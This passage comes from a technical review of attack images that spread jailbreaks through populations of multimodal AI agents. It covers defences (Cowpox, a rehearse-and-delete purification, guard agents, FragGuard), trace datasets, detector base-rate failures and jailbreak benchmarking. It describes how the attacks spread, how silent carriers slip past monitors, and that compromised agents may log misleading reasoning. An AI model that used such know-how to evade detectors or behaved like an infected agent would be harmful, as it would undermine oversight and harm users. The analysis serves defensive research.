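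The defence held up better against other changes. Raising the number of initially infected agents from one to sixteen shifted the whole curve earlier but hardly changed its height. In a population where each agent ran one of two VLMs and one of two retrieval encoders, the attack spread less well, while the cure worked about as well as before. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the cure only having to influence the retrieval encoder, whereas the attack image also has to control the VLM.

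Besides the monotonous conversations, the Cowpox paper lists two limits. The cure cannot restore everything an agent lost during the infection, unless a guarded agent kept a copy. Also, all the experiments use one environment, and a system whose agents work differently would need a different attack and version of the defence. The paper still argues that Cowpox should work widely, because it spreads by almost the same mechanism as the attack. That seems reasonable for systems where agents choose one stored picture by its score. It's less convincing for a system that forwards every picture it receives, because the cure would travel alongside the attack image and couldn't displace it by scoring higher.

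### A guard on every agent

Ma and colleagues call their method Foresight-Guided Local Purification. Each agent checks itself for infection before it talks to other agents, so nothing has to spread for the defence to work. To run the check, the agent pretends to be several different characters. A healthy agent's characters should choose different pictures and say different things about them, while an infected agent will keep choosing the attack image whichever character it plays.

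The method goes like this:

1. The agent draws four personas from a pool and pairs them as two questioners and two answerers. Each pair holds a conversation inside the agent, using its real album and the usual routine of plan, retrieval, question and answer.
2. The agent computes the entropy of the pictures that these conversations used.
3. It turns each conversation into a vector that represents its meaning, and computes one minus the average similarity between the vectors. This number is low if the conversations said much the same thing.
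4. It treats itself as infected only if both numbers fall below thresholds taken from clean populations.
5. If it is infected, it compares the average meaning of its rehearsals with that of the previous round. A large shift suggests that the attack image has just arrived, so the agent deletes its newest picture and its newest exchange. If there was little shift, the image has probably been there for some time, and the agent searches its album.

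Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, since a healthy agent may use the same picture twice but say different things about it. The check depends on differences between the personas. When Ma and colleagues gave every persona the same character, it missed more than three quarters of the infected agents, because healthy agents then behaved uniformly too.

The search in step 5 repeats the same check on parts of the album. Suppose the attack image is the fourth of ten pictures. The agent rehearses with the first five and then with the last five, and only the first group looks infected. It splits that group into two and three pictures and checks both. It doesn't split groups that small any further, so it deletes the whole infected group, including one or two harmless pictures.

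In the main runs, the cumulative infection rate without a defence reached 100% under all eight versions of the attack. With the method, it never exceeded 5.47% (seven of the 128 agents), and under most versions it was zero.

A cumulative rate of zero means that even the four agents that started with the image never produced the attacker's text, so they must have found and deleted the image before their first conversation. These runs are therefore good evidence about whether the first check works, but much weaker evidence about how the method handles an outbreak in progress. Ma and colleagues came closer to testing that when they started with up to 32 infected agents out of 128. The current rate rose briefly and returned to zero within two or three rounds. Larger albums, which take longer to search, also produced a small early rise.

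They then repeated one version of the attack on four open VLMs: LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL. Without a defence, the highest current rate ranged from about 91% to 100%, and every agent misbehaved at some point. With the method, no agent misbehaved on any of the four models. This is good evidence that the check doesn't depend on a peculiarity of LLaVA-1.5. However, the retrieval step and the style of attack were the same in every test, and all four models are small by current standards.

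The same paper's comparison with Cowpox is uneven, because Cowpox had to defend the population through a few agents while the rehearse-and-delete method ran on all 128. Cowpox let the cumulative rate come close to 100% in most of these runs, and did worse than in Wu and colleagues' own runs. A fairer comparison would run both defences on the same agents. If only four agents could rehearse, they might protect themselves but would do almost nothing for the other 124.

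### Why current and cumulative rates can disagree

Under Cowpox, with one of the two cures and against one version of the attack, the current infection rate was zero at round 50. However, 92% of the agents had already produced the attacker's text by round 32. The agents recovered completely, but the defence failed to prevent nearly all of them from being infected first.

Recovery lowers the current rate but not the cumulative rate. A defence that treats infected agents quickly can do well on the current rate and badly on the cumulative rate, and one that confines an infection without curing it does the opposite. Suppose one defence leaves 10% of agents permanently infected but protects the rest, while another lets each agent misbehave for a single round and then cures it for good. After 64 rounds, the current and cumulative rates are both 10% under the first defence, while under the second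 the current rate is zero and the cumulative rate is 100%.

Wu and colleagues found a milder case of this when they varied the album size under Cowpox. Smaller albums lowered the highest current rate but raised the final cumulative rate. Agents with small albums soon dropped the attack image, which kept the peak down, but they also dropped the cure and could catch the infection again. A designer's choice of album size would therefore depend on which rate they looked at.

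The better measure depends on what the attacker's text does. If infected agents only insult each other, the harm mostly ends when they stop, so the current rate is a sensible guide to the state of the system. If their output triggers a payment, deletes a file or sends private data to a stranger, curing the agents later doesn't undo the harm. The cumulative rate is then the better measure, and a defence that acts before the first bad output is much more useful than one that cleans up afterwards.

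Even the cumulative rate can understate such harm, because it counts each agent only once, however often it misbehaves. Every agent takes part in a conversation in every round, so an agent like Mary, infected for over twenty rounds, may produce the attacker's text more than twenty times. Adding up the number of misbehaving agents in each round would give the total number of harmful outputs, and researchers can already do this because they record the current rate throughout each run. Where a single act does all the damage, as when one agent leaks a password that every agent knows, the useful number is the chance that at least one agent misbehaves.

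The distinction also matters for the very low rates that Ma and colleagues report. In their runs, the four agents that start with the image also run the defence, but an attacker who hosts one of the agents has no reason to install it. Suppose the attacker's agent keeps the image and every other agent runs a perfect version of the defence. In about half of the rounds, the attacker's agent asks the question. The answerer then sees the image and writes the attacker's text in that same conversation, before it can rehearse with its new album, and deletes the image before its next chat.

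At most two of 128 agents misbehave in any round, so the current rate never exceeds 1.6%. But over 64 rounds the attacker's agent puts about 32 questions to about 28 different agents, and the cumulative rate passes 20%. With four attacking agents, it would pass 60%. This is still a large improvement, because the infection never spreads beyond the agents that the attacker contacts directly. However, the method protects an agent from pictures in its album but not from incoming ones, so a system where one bad answer does permanent damage would also need to check incoming pictures.

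### What the defences cost

Agents that deleted every picture on arrival would avoid infection but have no visual memory. Infection rates therefore have to be read alongside a measure of what the agents can still do, and the two defences have different drawbacks.

Wu and colleagues tested ordinary usefulness by giving every agent a request from LLaVA-Bench, a set of questions about images, in each round and having GPT-4o score the answers. Adding Cowpox made almost no difference in a population that nobody attacked, as might be expected with only four guarded agents, which act only on false alarms when there is no attack. Under attack, scores fell sharply, and with Cowpox they later recovered. The recovery matters more because it shows that cured agents can again answer questions unrelated to the cure.

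The researchers also checked whether a cure made from an attack image still shows what the original picture showed. They made attack images from 200 ordinary pictures, turned them into cures, and compared the agents' answers about both with their answers about the originals. On BLEU, which scores shared words and phrases from zero to one, answers about the attack images scored about 0.01 or less. Answers about the cures closely matched those about the originals, scoring between 0.82 and 0.87.

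The trouble is that agents talk about little else. Ma and colleagues measured how varied the retrieved pictures were over a whole run, as a percentage of the variety in a population without an attack. After 64 rounds on LLaVA-1.5, the figure was 27–29% with no defence, 41–60% with Cowpox and 100% with their own method.

That last number doesn't hold for every model. On Qwen2-VL the method had kept 96% of the normal variety by round 64, but on InternVL2 it had kept only 54%. The measure accumulates from the start of the run, so the later rounds must have been worse than 54% suggests. If the clean population's variety stayed roughly constant, the defended population had only about 35% of it in the second half of the run. No agent showed the attacker's text in that run, so the attack can't have caused the loss by making agents misbehave. The defence itself may have caused it by repeatedly deleting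 harmless pictures. The paper's table includes the InternVL2 figures, but its discussion of variety covers only the other three models.

The number of harmless pictures the method deletes depends on the repair it uses. Deleting only the newest picture removes no harmless ones if that picture is the attack image, but the album search is less precise. Ma and colleagues tested the repairs on 1,000 agents, of which 40% held two attack images, 40% held one and 20% held none. The method removed 97.7% of the attack images and kept 80.6% of the harmless pictures. The cruder alternative of deleting the later half of every album removed only about 52% of the attack images.

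The search loses nearly a fifth of the harmless pictures almost entirely because it stops at groups of three. If each album holds ten pictures and the attack images sit at random positions, even a search that never makes a mistake would keep only 80.4% of the harmless pictures. An agent with one attack image loses 1.6 harmless pictures on average, and an agent with two loses 2.7. A better detector would barely improve the figure. Searching down to single pictures would improve it more, but it would take more rehearsals, and an agent can't show much variety when it has only one picture to talk about.

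False alarms add to the loss. In a separate test, the check wrongly flagged about 6% or 7% of clean agents. If that rate applied in every round of a live run, a clean agent would have about four false alarms in 64 rounds and could lose a picture each time. Ma and colleagues don't report a run with the defence switched on and no attack, which would be the simplest way to measure the effect of false alarms.

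The method also needs a lot of extra computing. Ma and colleagues report that four personas take 2.0 times as long as one, six take 3.1 times and eight take 4.0 times. They chose four as a compromise. But these figures only compare versions of the defence, so they don't measure how much slower a defended population is than an undefended one.

By a rough count, rehearsal multiplies the number of model calls by five, not counting album searches. Every agent rehearses two conversations before each real one, and the two rehearsals take six calls. Added to the usual one and a half calls per agent per round, that makes seven and a half. For 128 agents over 64 rounds, the total rises from about 12,300 calls to about 61,000, and it is higher if the agents rehearse several exchanges per pair. Ma and colleagues point out that agents could rehearse while idle, which would shorten the wait for users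 but wouldn't reduce the number of calls. Cowpox needs much less computation, since only the guarded agents do extra work.

### Teams that have a task

The agents in the standard test system have no joint task, so these experiments can't show whether a defence makes a team worse at its job. Researchers have studied this effect directly in text-only agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 research agenda, includes the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination in its definition of the field.

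In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated agents working towards a shared goal while an attacker controls one of them and uses it to corrupt the rest. They tried general safety instructions and two "vaccines", which are false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. These defences reduced how far malicious instructions spread and how many the agents carried out, but tended to make the agents less willing or able to collaborate. An agent that has learned to be suspicious of odd requests may also refuse one from an honest agent.

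The defences that Peigné and colleagues describe have a different kind of side effect from those in the image experiments. They change how an agent treats the other agents it works with, whereas Cowpox and the rehearse-and-delete method change which pictures an agent has or prefers. An agent that had become too wary to help would not show up in a measure of picture variety, and a measure of cooperation might not detect that an agent had lost a fifth of its album.

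*INFA-Guard* (2026) reports both attack success and task success for groups of text-only agents that answer questions together. In one set of undefended runs, attack success rose from 50.0% to 79.3% over three successive measurements, while task success fell from 51.7% to 16.7%. In another set, where the attack was much weaker, attack success rose from 6.7% to 18.0% and task success fell from 93.3% to 81.7%. Without a defence, the two measures add up to roughly 100%, because an agent that adopts the attacker's wrong answer also gets the question wrong.

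With a defence in place, attack success can fall without any gain in task performance. The prompts in *INFA-Guard* warn agents that some of the others may be attackers or may have been misled, and such a warning could also lead an agent to reject a correct answer. Both measures could be tested with vision-language agents if they had a shared task, such as sorting a set of photographs. The test would show whether losing a fifth of the album, or talking mostly about one cured picture, stops a team from doing its work.

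## Scoring defences on recorded traces

Researchers have to run the models again for each defence they test live, but they can reuse a recorded trace as often as they like. Every detector then faces the same events, so none gains an advantage from how the agents happened to be paired. A recording shows whether a defence would have noticed an infection, but not what the agents would have done next.

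### What a trace should contain

For each chat in the standard test system, a trace should give the round, the questioner, the answerer, the plan, the retrieved image, the question and the answer. It should also include both agents' albums and chat histories, because an agent that is the answerer several times in a row can carry the attack image without showing it. The images have to be the original files, because a caption leaves out the alteration that makes an attack image work, and compression may damage it. If the trace also includes the role descriptions, prompts, model versions and random pairings, someone else could restart the run from any round.

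Each agent also needs two labels per round, one for whether it carries the attack image and one for whether it wrote the attacker's text. Datasets about agent safety usually label only behaviour. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which tests detectors that read a model's internal states, counts an agent as safe if it reads a planted instruction and ignores it. That is sensible for one agent working for one user, but in a population, a carrier that behaves well may still pass the image on. A score based only on behaviour would count detecting that carrier as a false alarm.

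Traces of agents that use tools need more fields. The synthetic traces in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) record timestamps, agent identifiers, tool calls, parameters and status codes in a standard format for software logs. The recording tool in *OpenCUA* (2025) captures a person's computer use as screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and accessibility trees, which describe the screen's contents in text. An altered picture would appear in the video but might not show up in the tree.

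The order of events also matters, and it is clear in the standard test system because that system runs in rounds. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that agents on separate machines may have clocks that disagree, in which case a trace can't reliably show which agent's message caused which agent's mistake. Some detectors are less accurate when agents act asynchronously. In one test in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), the G-Safeguard detector's false-positive rate rose from 20% when agents acted synchronously to 45% when they didn't. The rate for the paper's own method, which reads each model's activations, rose only from 4% to 5%. But a trace contains activations only if someone saved them during the run, which requires access to the model's internals.

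An agent's own account of its reasoning is weaker evidence than a log kept by the software around it. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) warns that a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning.

### Traces as material for attacks and thresholds

Gu and colleagues used recordings to develop their attack. They ran 64 agents with no attack and sampled 512 chat records, the number of chats those agents hold in sixteen rounds. Each record contained the plan and the prompts that the two agents received, so the researchers could prepare an image that worked across many conversations. Infection at round 16 was generally higher with more records, but the image could still spread widely with few. A company that publishes its agents' ordinary conversations may therefore be helping an attacker, even if the logs contain no secrets.

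Ma and colleagues set the alarm thresholds for their rehearsal check using clean runs. For each of the check's two signals, they place the threshold so that a chosen proportion of the clean values falls at or below it. If that proportion is 5%, each signal alone would flag about 5% of healthy agents. The check requires both signals to be low, so it would flag at most that many.

This works less well for the variety of retrieved pictures. With four personas, an agent holds two rehearsals. If each yields one picture, the entropy is either zero or one bit, so the signal shows only whether both rehearsals used the same picture. A clean agent choosing at random from ten pictures would repeat itself a tenth of the time. When Ma and colleagues used this signal alone, it wrongly flagged 12.3% of clean agents. No threshold could make it much more precise, so most of the fine adjustment has to be made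 with the other signal, the similarity of the conversations.

Simulated traces can also serve as labelled test data. Unlike recordings of real systems, they don't require anyone to judge what went wrong, because the simulation software tracks which albums contain the attack image and can match the attacker's text exactly.

### Replay and live runs

Suppose a trace includes the five chats below, one from each round, and Ana starts with an ideal attack image in her album.

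| Round | Recorded chat | The same chat if a defence deletes Cleo's copy after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana shows Ben the attack image | Unchanged |
| 2 | Cleo shows Dev a lamp | Unchanged |
| 3 | Ben shows Cleo the attack image | Unchanged |
| 4 | Cleo shows Dev the attack image | Cleo shows Dev some other picture |
| 5 | Dev shows Eli the attack image | Dev shows Eli some other picture |

The trace doesn't record which picture Cleo would have chosen in round 4, what she would have asked about it or how Dev would have answered. Dev would have had a different history and album in round 5, and so might have written a different plan. In a replay, the defence still receives the recorded rounds. If it flags Dev in round 5, it gets credit for detecting an infection it would already have prevented.

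Researchers can't fix this by adjusting the totals. If they count every infection recorded after round 3, the defence gets no credit for cleaning Cleo's album. Excluding Dev and Eli because their copies came through Cleo gives the defence too much credit, since Ana and Ben still carry the image and may pass it to both of them later.

A better method is to restart the simulation from the saved state after round 3, keeping the original pairings. The later rounds are run live and need new model calls, but the first three don't have to be repeated. Researchers who study why teams of agents fail do something similar. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of that work, describes methods that label failures by counterfactual replay, which means changing part of a run and checking whether the outcome changes. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction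 could have reversed the failure. That mistake can't be identified from a trace alone, because the trace doesn't show what would have happened if the mistake had been corrected.

Plain replay is enough to measure how well a defence detects infections. It can give the share of infected agents that a detector flags, the share of clean agents that it wrongly flags, and the delay between the attack image's arrival and the first alarm. Delay matters because an ideal attack image gains about 50% more carriers per round early on, so two extra rounds of delay mean about 2.25 times as many carriers. The average delay over detected cases can be misleading, since a detector that finds only the obvious infections may find them quickly. The share of infected agents flagged within one, two or five rounds is more useful.

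Containment and recovery can only be measured in a live run. Measuring how a defence affects conversation also requires one, because deleting a harmless picture changes later chats. A cure that spreads between agents must be tested live too, since a trace recorded without the cure can't show where it would have spread.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* uses both replay and simulation. Its public benchmark has 303 runs in which agents use tools and talk to simulated colleagues, some of whom press the agents to do something unsafe. The researchers could only replay those traces, so they also ran two multi-agent systems. In one, an outside agent tries to obtain a vault key, and in the other, a compromised insider tries to destroy a data store. Running a system lets researchers decide what to record, but to test containment they would also have to let the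 auditor's alarms affect the run.

### Reading the detector scores

Wu and colleagues tested the check that guarded agents apply to their own answers. Their samples combined harmful outputs from AdvBench, which was also the source of Gu and colleagues' targets, with harmless chats between their own agents. Checking one turn gave an accuracy of 84.7%, an "FPR" of 2.8% and an "FNR" of 12.5%. Checking three turns, any of which could flag a sample, gave 89.1%, 7.9% and 3.0%.

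The published false-positive and false-negative figures must be shares of all samples, because in each test they and the accuracy add up to exactly 100%. Normally, a false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless samples that a detector wrongly flags, and a false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful samples that it misses. Under those definitions, the one-turn check would be right on 97.2% of harmless samples and 87.5% of harmful ones. Its overall accuracy would then fall between those two numbers, whatever the mix of samples, but the published accuracy is lower than both.

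The ordinary rates are therefore higher, by an amount that depends on the share of samples that were harmful. If half were harmful, the one-turn check missed 25% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. With three turns, it missed 6% and wrongly flagged 15.8%.

Wu and colleagues argue that a weak check is good enough because a guarded agent encounters the attack image repeatedly. If misses were independent, a 25% miss rate would fall to 1.6% over three turns, well below 6%. But on this assumed mix, some harmful answers seem to get past the check repeatedly, and an attacker would want to use those. More encounters would then help less than Wu and colleagues expect. Their claim that false alarms matter little is better supported, since only a few agents run the check.

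Ma and colleagues tested their detector under eight versions of the attack. In one of them, precision was 86.00%, meaning that 86% of the flagged agents really were infected. Recall, the share of infected agents that the detector flagged, was 95.56%, and the false-positive rate was 6.67%. These three figures determine how many agents were infected. If $\pi$ is the infected share, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

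$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives 30%. But according to the paper, 70% of the 800 agents in the test were infected, and at that share precision would have been 97%. All eight sets of results fit 225 infected agents and 525 clean ones, and a separate test of the method's components fits 240 infected and 560 clean. The paper probably gives the clean share by mistake, although that doesn't explain why the main test seems to have had 750 agents rather than 800.

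In the component test, combining the two signals gives a recall of 95.4%, compared with 91.3% for conversation similarity alone. But an alarm requires both signals, so the combination can't catch more agents than either signal alone if the thresholds and rehearsals are the same. The thresholds or the rehearsals must have differed between the tests, which makes it hard to say how much combining the signals helps.

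The infected share matters because a real population would normally have few infected agents or none. The table shows how the same detector, with 95.56% recall and a 6.67% false-positive rate, would perform on 128 agents.

| Infected agents | Correct alarms per check | False alarms per check | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85.6 | 2.6 | 97% |
| 30% | 36.7 | 6.0 | 86% |
| 4 of 128 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 32% |
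| 1 of 128 | 0.96 | 8.5 | 10% |
| None | 0 | 8.5 | 0% |

The detector is equally good in every row. When one agent is infected, the detector will probably flag it, but it will also flag eight or nine clean agents. This is the base-rate problem. When infections are rare, even a small error rate among the many clean agents produces more false alarms than true ones. The activation-based method in *When Agents Go Rogue* has a false-positive rate of 4%, but its precision would be only about 16% with one infected agent in 128.

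Ma and colleagues' detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.75% for half of its alarms to be correct at that level of infection. Requiring two alarms in a row would instead raise precision to about 62% and lower recall to 91%, if errors in successive rounds were independent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an agent that looks suspicious in one round has nearly the same album in the next. An infected agent could also pass the image on before the second alarm.

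Whether 10% precision is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Human staff could hardly investigate nine agents every round to find one infection. An automatic repair that deletes a picture or two is more tolerable, although the deletions add up.

Traces from undefended runs tend to hide this problem. Most agents in them are infected by the later rounds, so nearly every alarm is correct when scores are pooled over the whole run. A working defence would mostly operate at the low infected shares in the bottom rows of the table. Researchers should report recall and the false-positive rate separately, so readers can calculate precision for whatever infected share they expect.

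### Public collections of traces

Researchers released many collections of agent traces in 2025 and 2026. Some are for testing detectors of unsafe behaviour, and others are for testing methods of finding which agent or step made a team fail.

For safety detectors, *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 traces of agents using tools, and *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides 12,536. *StepShield* (2026) covers agents that write code and marks the step where each violation begins. For team failures, *MASIF* (2026) covers tasks such as web navigation and research. *DCFA* uses an older set, Who&When, and *VerifyMAS* (2026) uses AEGIS, which covers mathematics, programming and general questions.

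| Collection | Traces | Agents per trace | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench, from Li and colleagues | 1,000 | One | Generation plan, then a full check by five reviewers |
| AgentDrift, from Pinjari and Saint-Germain | 12,536 | One | Generation instructions; people checked 1,200 |
| *StepShield* | 9,429 | One | Annotation of the step where matched safe and unsafe traces diverge |
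| *MASIF* | 1,828 | Several | A language model, with other models re-labelling a sample |
| Who&When, used in *DCFA* | 184 | Several | People |
| AEGIS, used in *VerifyMAS* | 9,533 | Several | Errors inserted by software |

None of these six is built around images. Li and colleagues' traces are synthetic. Language models write the user's request, tool calls, tool results and agent's replies from a plan that specifies where the risk enters. Human reviewers changed only five safe-or-unsafe labels but made 165 corrections to the finer labels for the cause, type and consequence of a failure. Li and colleagues say that the benchmark tests judges of finished traces and doesn't measure how often deployed agents misbehave.

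Their results show why a single score can mislead. The best model they tested, GPT-5.4, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.7%. Its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 40% of the safe traces. Precision was 68.5% because about half the traces are unsafe. If only one trace in a hundred were unsafe, precision would be about 2%. Newer models may do better, but they would need a far lower false-positive rate to be useful where misbehaviour is rare. Llama Guard 3, an earlier safety filter, caught only 3.8% of the unsafe traces. Wu and colleagues suggest Llama Guard as a stronger check for Cowpox, and it may suit single answers better than whole traces.

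Some collections can't be used to measure false alarms because they contain no safe traces. *RePolicy* (2026) evaluates judges on six benchmarks, one of which has 2,653 traces, all unsafe. A program that flagged everything would get a perfect score on that benchmark. In one part of *StepShield*, by contrast, only 8.1% of the traces are unsafe.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain included two kinds of trace that a crude detector gets wrong. In one, the agent meets a planted instruction and refuses it. In the other, everything is legitimate but something looks suspicious, such as a colleague's request to forward a report to the company's own audit address. The second kind fooled the language model they used to screen the data. A simple classifier based on surface features caught 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent obeyed the attacker until the end, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent took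 one or two bad steps and then recovered. A population test could use similar cases, such as carriers that write the attacker's text only occasionally, and healthy agents with good reason to keep discussing one picture.

The collections with several agents mostly concern honest mistakes, and annotators often disagree about which agent made them. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators first worked independently, and their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports lower agreement on a more detailed labelling task. A fourth annotator made the final decision on 536 cases, and all three earlier annotators fully supported it in only 35% of them, while none did in 19%. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the competing explanations, because annotators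 may reasonably disagree about what the agents should have done.

*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* comes closer to infectious attacks. Its synthetic logs include attacks split among two to five agents. One agent might query a database, another compress the result and a third upload it, so that no single action looks alarming. But a language model wrote the logs from templates, and they record tool calls, not images.

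Images matter more in traces of agents that operate a computer screen. *Safactory* (2026) includes 10,496 traces of agents using a desktop's graphical interface, with risks such as phishing pages and misleading pop-ups. These could help test a filter for hostile screens, but they show agents interacting with software, not passing images to one another. *AgentHazard* (2026) also covers computer-use agents, but builds its cases from code, configuration files, logs and shell commands rather than images.

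The monitor in *ProjGuard* (2026) reads only the agent's written responses. If it raises an alarm, a VLM examines the context, including images. This saves computing power, and a text trace is enough to test the first stage. The monitor would be poorly suited to detecting a silent carrier, because an agent that holds the attack image but hasn't yet used it may write nothing unusual.

Few collections include logs from a working product. *TraceAegis* (2025) combines generated traces with logs from a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The company's own testers planted the attacks, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often outsiders attack the agent.

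None of these collections combines several agents, images and an infectious attack. The closest match is the set of simulation traces that Ma and colleagues list among their paper's materials.

### Leakage

A detector can score well by recognising something other than the attack. This problem, called leakage, happens when test traces share details with the material researchers used to build the attack or the defence.

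Pinjari and Saint-Germain found a clear case of this problem in their own data. Each trace has an invented user with a name, an employer and a list of contacts. They meant the different kinds of trace to share the same 50 users in each of five subject areas. But the generation jobs all started before the shared list existed, and many made their own lists. The collection ended up with 1,141 sets of user details instead of 250. In four of the five areas, most users appear in only one kind of trace. A detector could therefore learn to associate a particular bank customer with attacks without learning to recognise the attacks themselves.

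The chat simulations could have the same flaw. If all the infected traces came from one population and all the clean ones from another, a detector might learn to recognise the characters instead of the infection. Gu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing their image on agents with new roles. But these agents still used the models and chat routine they had prepared the attack for, so the test did not cover a new kind of system.

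A defence can also be fitted too closely to clean runs. If the agents used to set its alarm thresholds have the same roles and pictures as the test population, the measured false-positive rate may be lower than it would be for agents with other jobs. For example, agents that inspect photographs of one circuit board all day would choose similar pictures and say similar things about them, so thresholds set on *Animal Crossing* characters chatting about furniture might flag most of these agents as infected.

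Attacks can also recur across a dataset. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) pairs every generated user task with the same set of planted instructions, which shows how each instruction works against many kinds of ordinary behaviour. But if a detector were trained on a random half of the traces, most of the instructions in the other half would also be in its training data. *StepShield* reduces this risk with 216 test traces built from templates that its training traces don't use.

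A subtler problem arises when a detector and a benchmark use similar categories. *AgentDoG* (2026) introduces a detector and evaluates it on an earlier edition of ATBench. It uses the same numbers of categories for causes, failures and consequences as Li and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' tests, a four-billion-parameter AgentDoG model correctly identified the cause of an unsafe trace 46.8% of the time, compared with 33.6% for GPT-5.4, which was better at deciding whether a trace was unsafe. AgentDoG may be better at diagnosis, or it may have benefited from learning similar categories.

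To limit leakage in tests of infectious attacks, researchers should assign whole runs to either development or testing. Splitting one run by round isn't enough, because an album gains at most one picture per round, so an agent in round 21 looks much as it did in round 20. The test runs should also have their own roles, ordinary pictures, attack images and target texts. To show that a defence works on other systems, the test runs also need different prompts and models.

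This also changes how many independent examples a test contains. If Ma and colleagues' 225 infected agents all held copies of one attack image, the test would cover only one image. Adding agents would give a more precise estimate of how well the detector handles that image, but little evidence of how well it handles others. Researchers would need more attack images to measure that.

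## Benchmarks of single models and guard agents

Researchers most commonly test a jailbreak defence by giving one model a fixed set of harmful requests, with and without the defence, and comparing how often it complies. For a VLM, each request is usually a picture with a question. This kind of test needs neither a population nor a trace, and it uses the least compute. Four models answering 500 requests under four set-ups produce 8,000 answers, whereas Ma and colleagues' main comparison of defended populations took nearly 300,000 model calls.

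The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. Some researchers allow one attempt per request. Others allow many, and count the request as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a $p=1\%$ chance of success per attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 60% after 90 attempts, although the attack is no better. In the paper's tests on the open model Vicuna-7B, one attack had a success rate of 64% and another 32%. After the researchers changed the number of attempts and the way the first attack searched for prompts, the first attack's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%.

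In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a published comparison of attack success rates, 89% against 31%, in which the first attack had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. They also gave Llama 2 7B 160 unaltered requests, fifty times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, though with a different judge. A fair benchmark therefore needs a baseline that repeats each unaltered request as many times as the attacker is allowed to try.

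### Guard agents around a VLM

*Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) surrounds a VLM with guard agents. A Shield agent sorts requests into 45 policy categories and decides whether to block, forward or reframe each one. If it forwards or reframes a request, it adds instructions about what the answer should and should not contain. An Evaluator then classifies the VLM's answer, and a Reflector checks it for safety problems. If the Reflector finds one, it describes the problem and a fix, and the VLM tries again.

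The evaluation tested four open VLMs on 100 requests from each of five collections. It counted harmful answers, clear refusals and "non-following" answers, which are irrelevant or nonsensical. Non-following answers matter because they lower the attack success rate without making the model safer. The table compares each model alone with the same model under both Shield and Reflector. The last column gives accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

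| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals | Non-following | MMBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68% → 53% | 15% → 30% | 17% → 17% | 80% → 82% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 71% → 63% | 20% → 28% | 9% → 9% | 82% → 84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63% → 63% | 25% → 33% | 12% → 5% | 92% → 90% |
| LLaMA 3.2 Vision | 6% → 23% | 21% → 38% | 73% → 39% | 74% → 68% |

With Ren and colleagues' method, attack success fell by 15 and 8 points on the two LLaVA models, stayed the same on Qwen and rose by 17 points on LLaMA. The average over the four models fell from 52% to 50.5%. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the method reduces attack success by 7–19%.

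LLaMA's figure started low because it failed to give a usable answer to nearly three quarters of the requests. The defence made its answers more coherent, apparently because the guards' instructions helped it interpret the requests. But the defence also made the model more dangerous. Among the requests that LLaMA either refused or complied with, the share it complied with rose from 22% to 38%.

The results depended heavily on the type of attack. On LLaVA-1.5, attack success fell from 37% to 2% for AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful written requests, but rose from 66% to 80% for FigStep, which puts the harmful text in a picture. These figures may be unreliable, because several rows in the breakdown don't add up to 100%. For example, the three outcomes for undefended LLaVA-1.5 on AdvBench add up to 134%.

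The guards are fast. The Shield added about 0.015 seconds and the Reflector about 1.5 seconds, while writing the answer took roughly 9.5 seconds. Their effect on ordinary users is less clear. MMBench accuracy changed by between −6 and +2 points, but few MMBench questions resemble dangerous requests, so the benchmark can't measure how often the guards refuse harmless requests that do. A better test would include questions such as how to recognise a phishing email.

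### Checking answers piece by piece

A guard can also check the VLM's answer after it is written. *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard of this kind called FragGuard. It cuts the answer into pieces of a fixed length, and three language models score each piece for harm. If any score exceeds a threshold, FragGuard replaces the whole answer with a standard refusal.

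The attack spreads a harmful request over three turns of conversation and needs only the access of an ordinary user. The requests came from MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 kinds of prohibited or restricted use. Two judge models scored the final answers from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the higher score was at least 4.

| Model | No defence | Guards read the whole answer | Guards read pieces (FragGuard) |
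|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 91.50% | 4.42% | 0.96% |
| GPT-4o | 77.31% | 13.46% | 8.08% |

Most of the gain comes from simply having other models check the answer. The percentages are consistent with a set of 520 requests, so cutting up the answers prevented a further 18 successful jailbreaks on LLaVA and 28 on GPT-4o.

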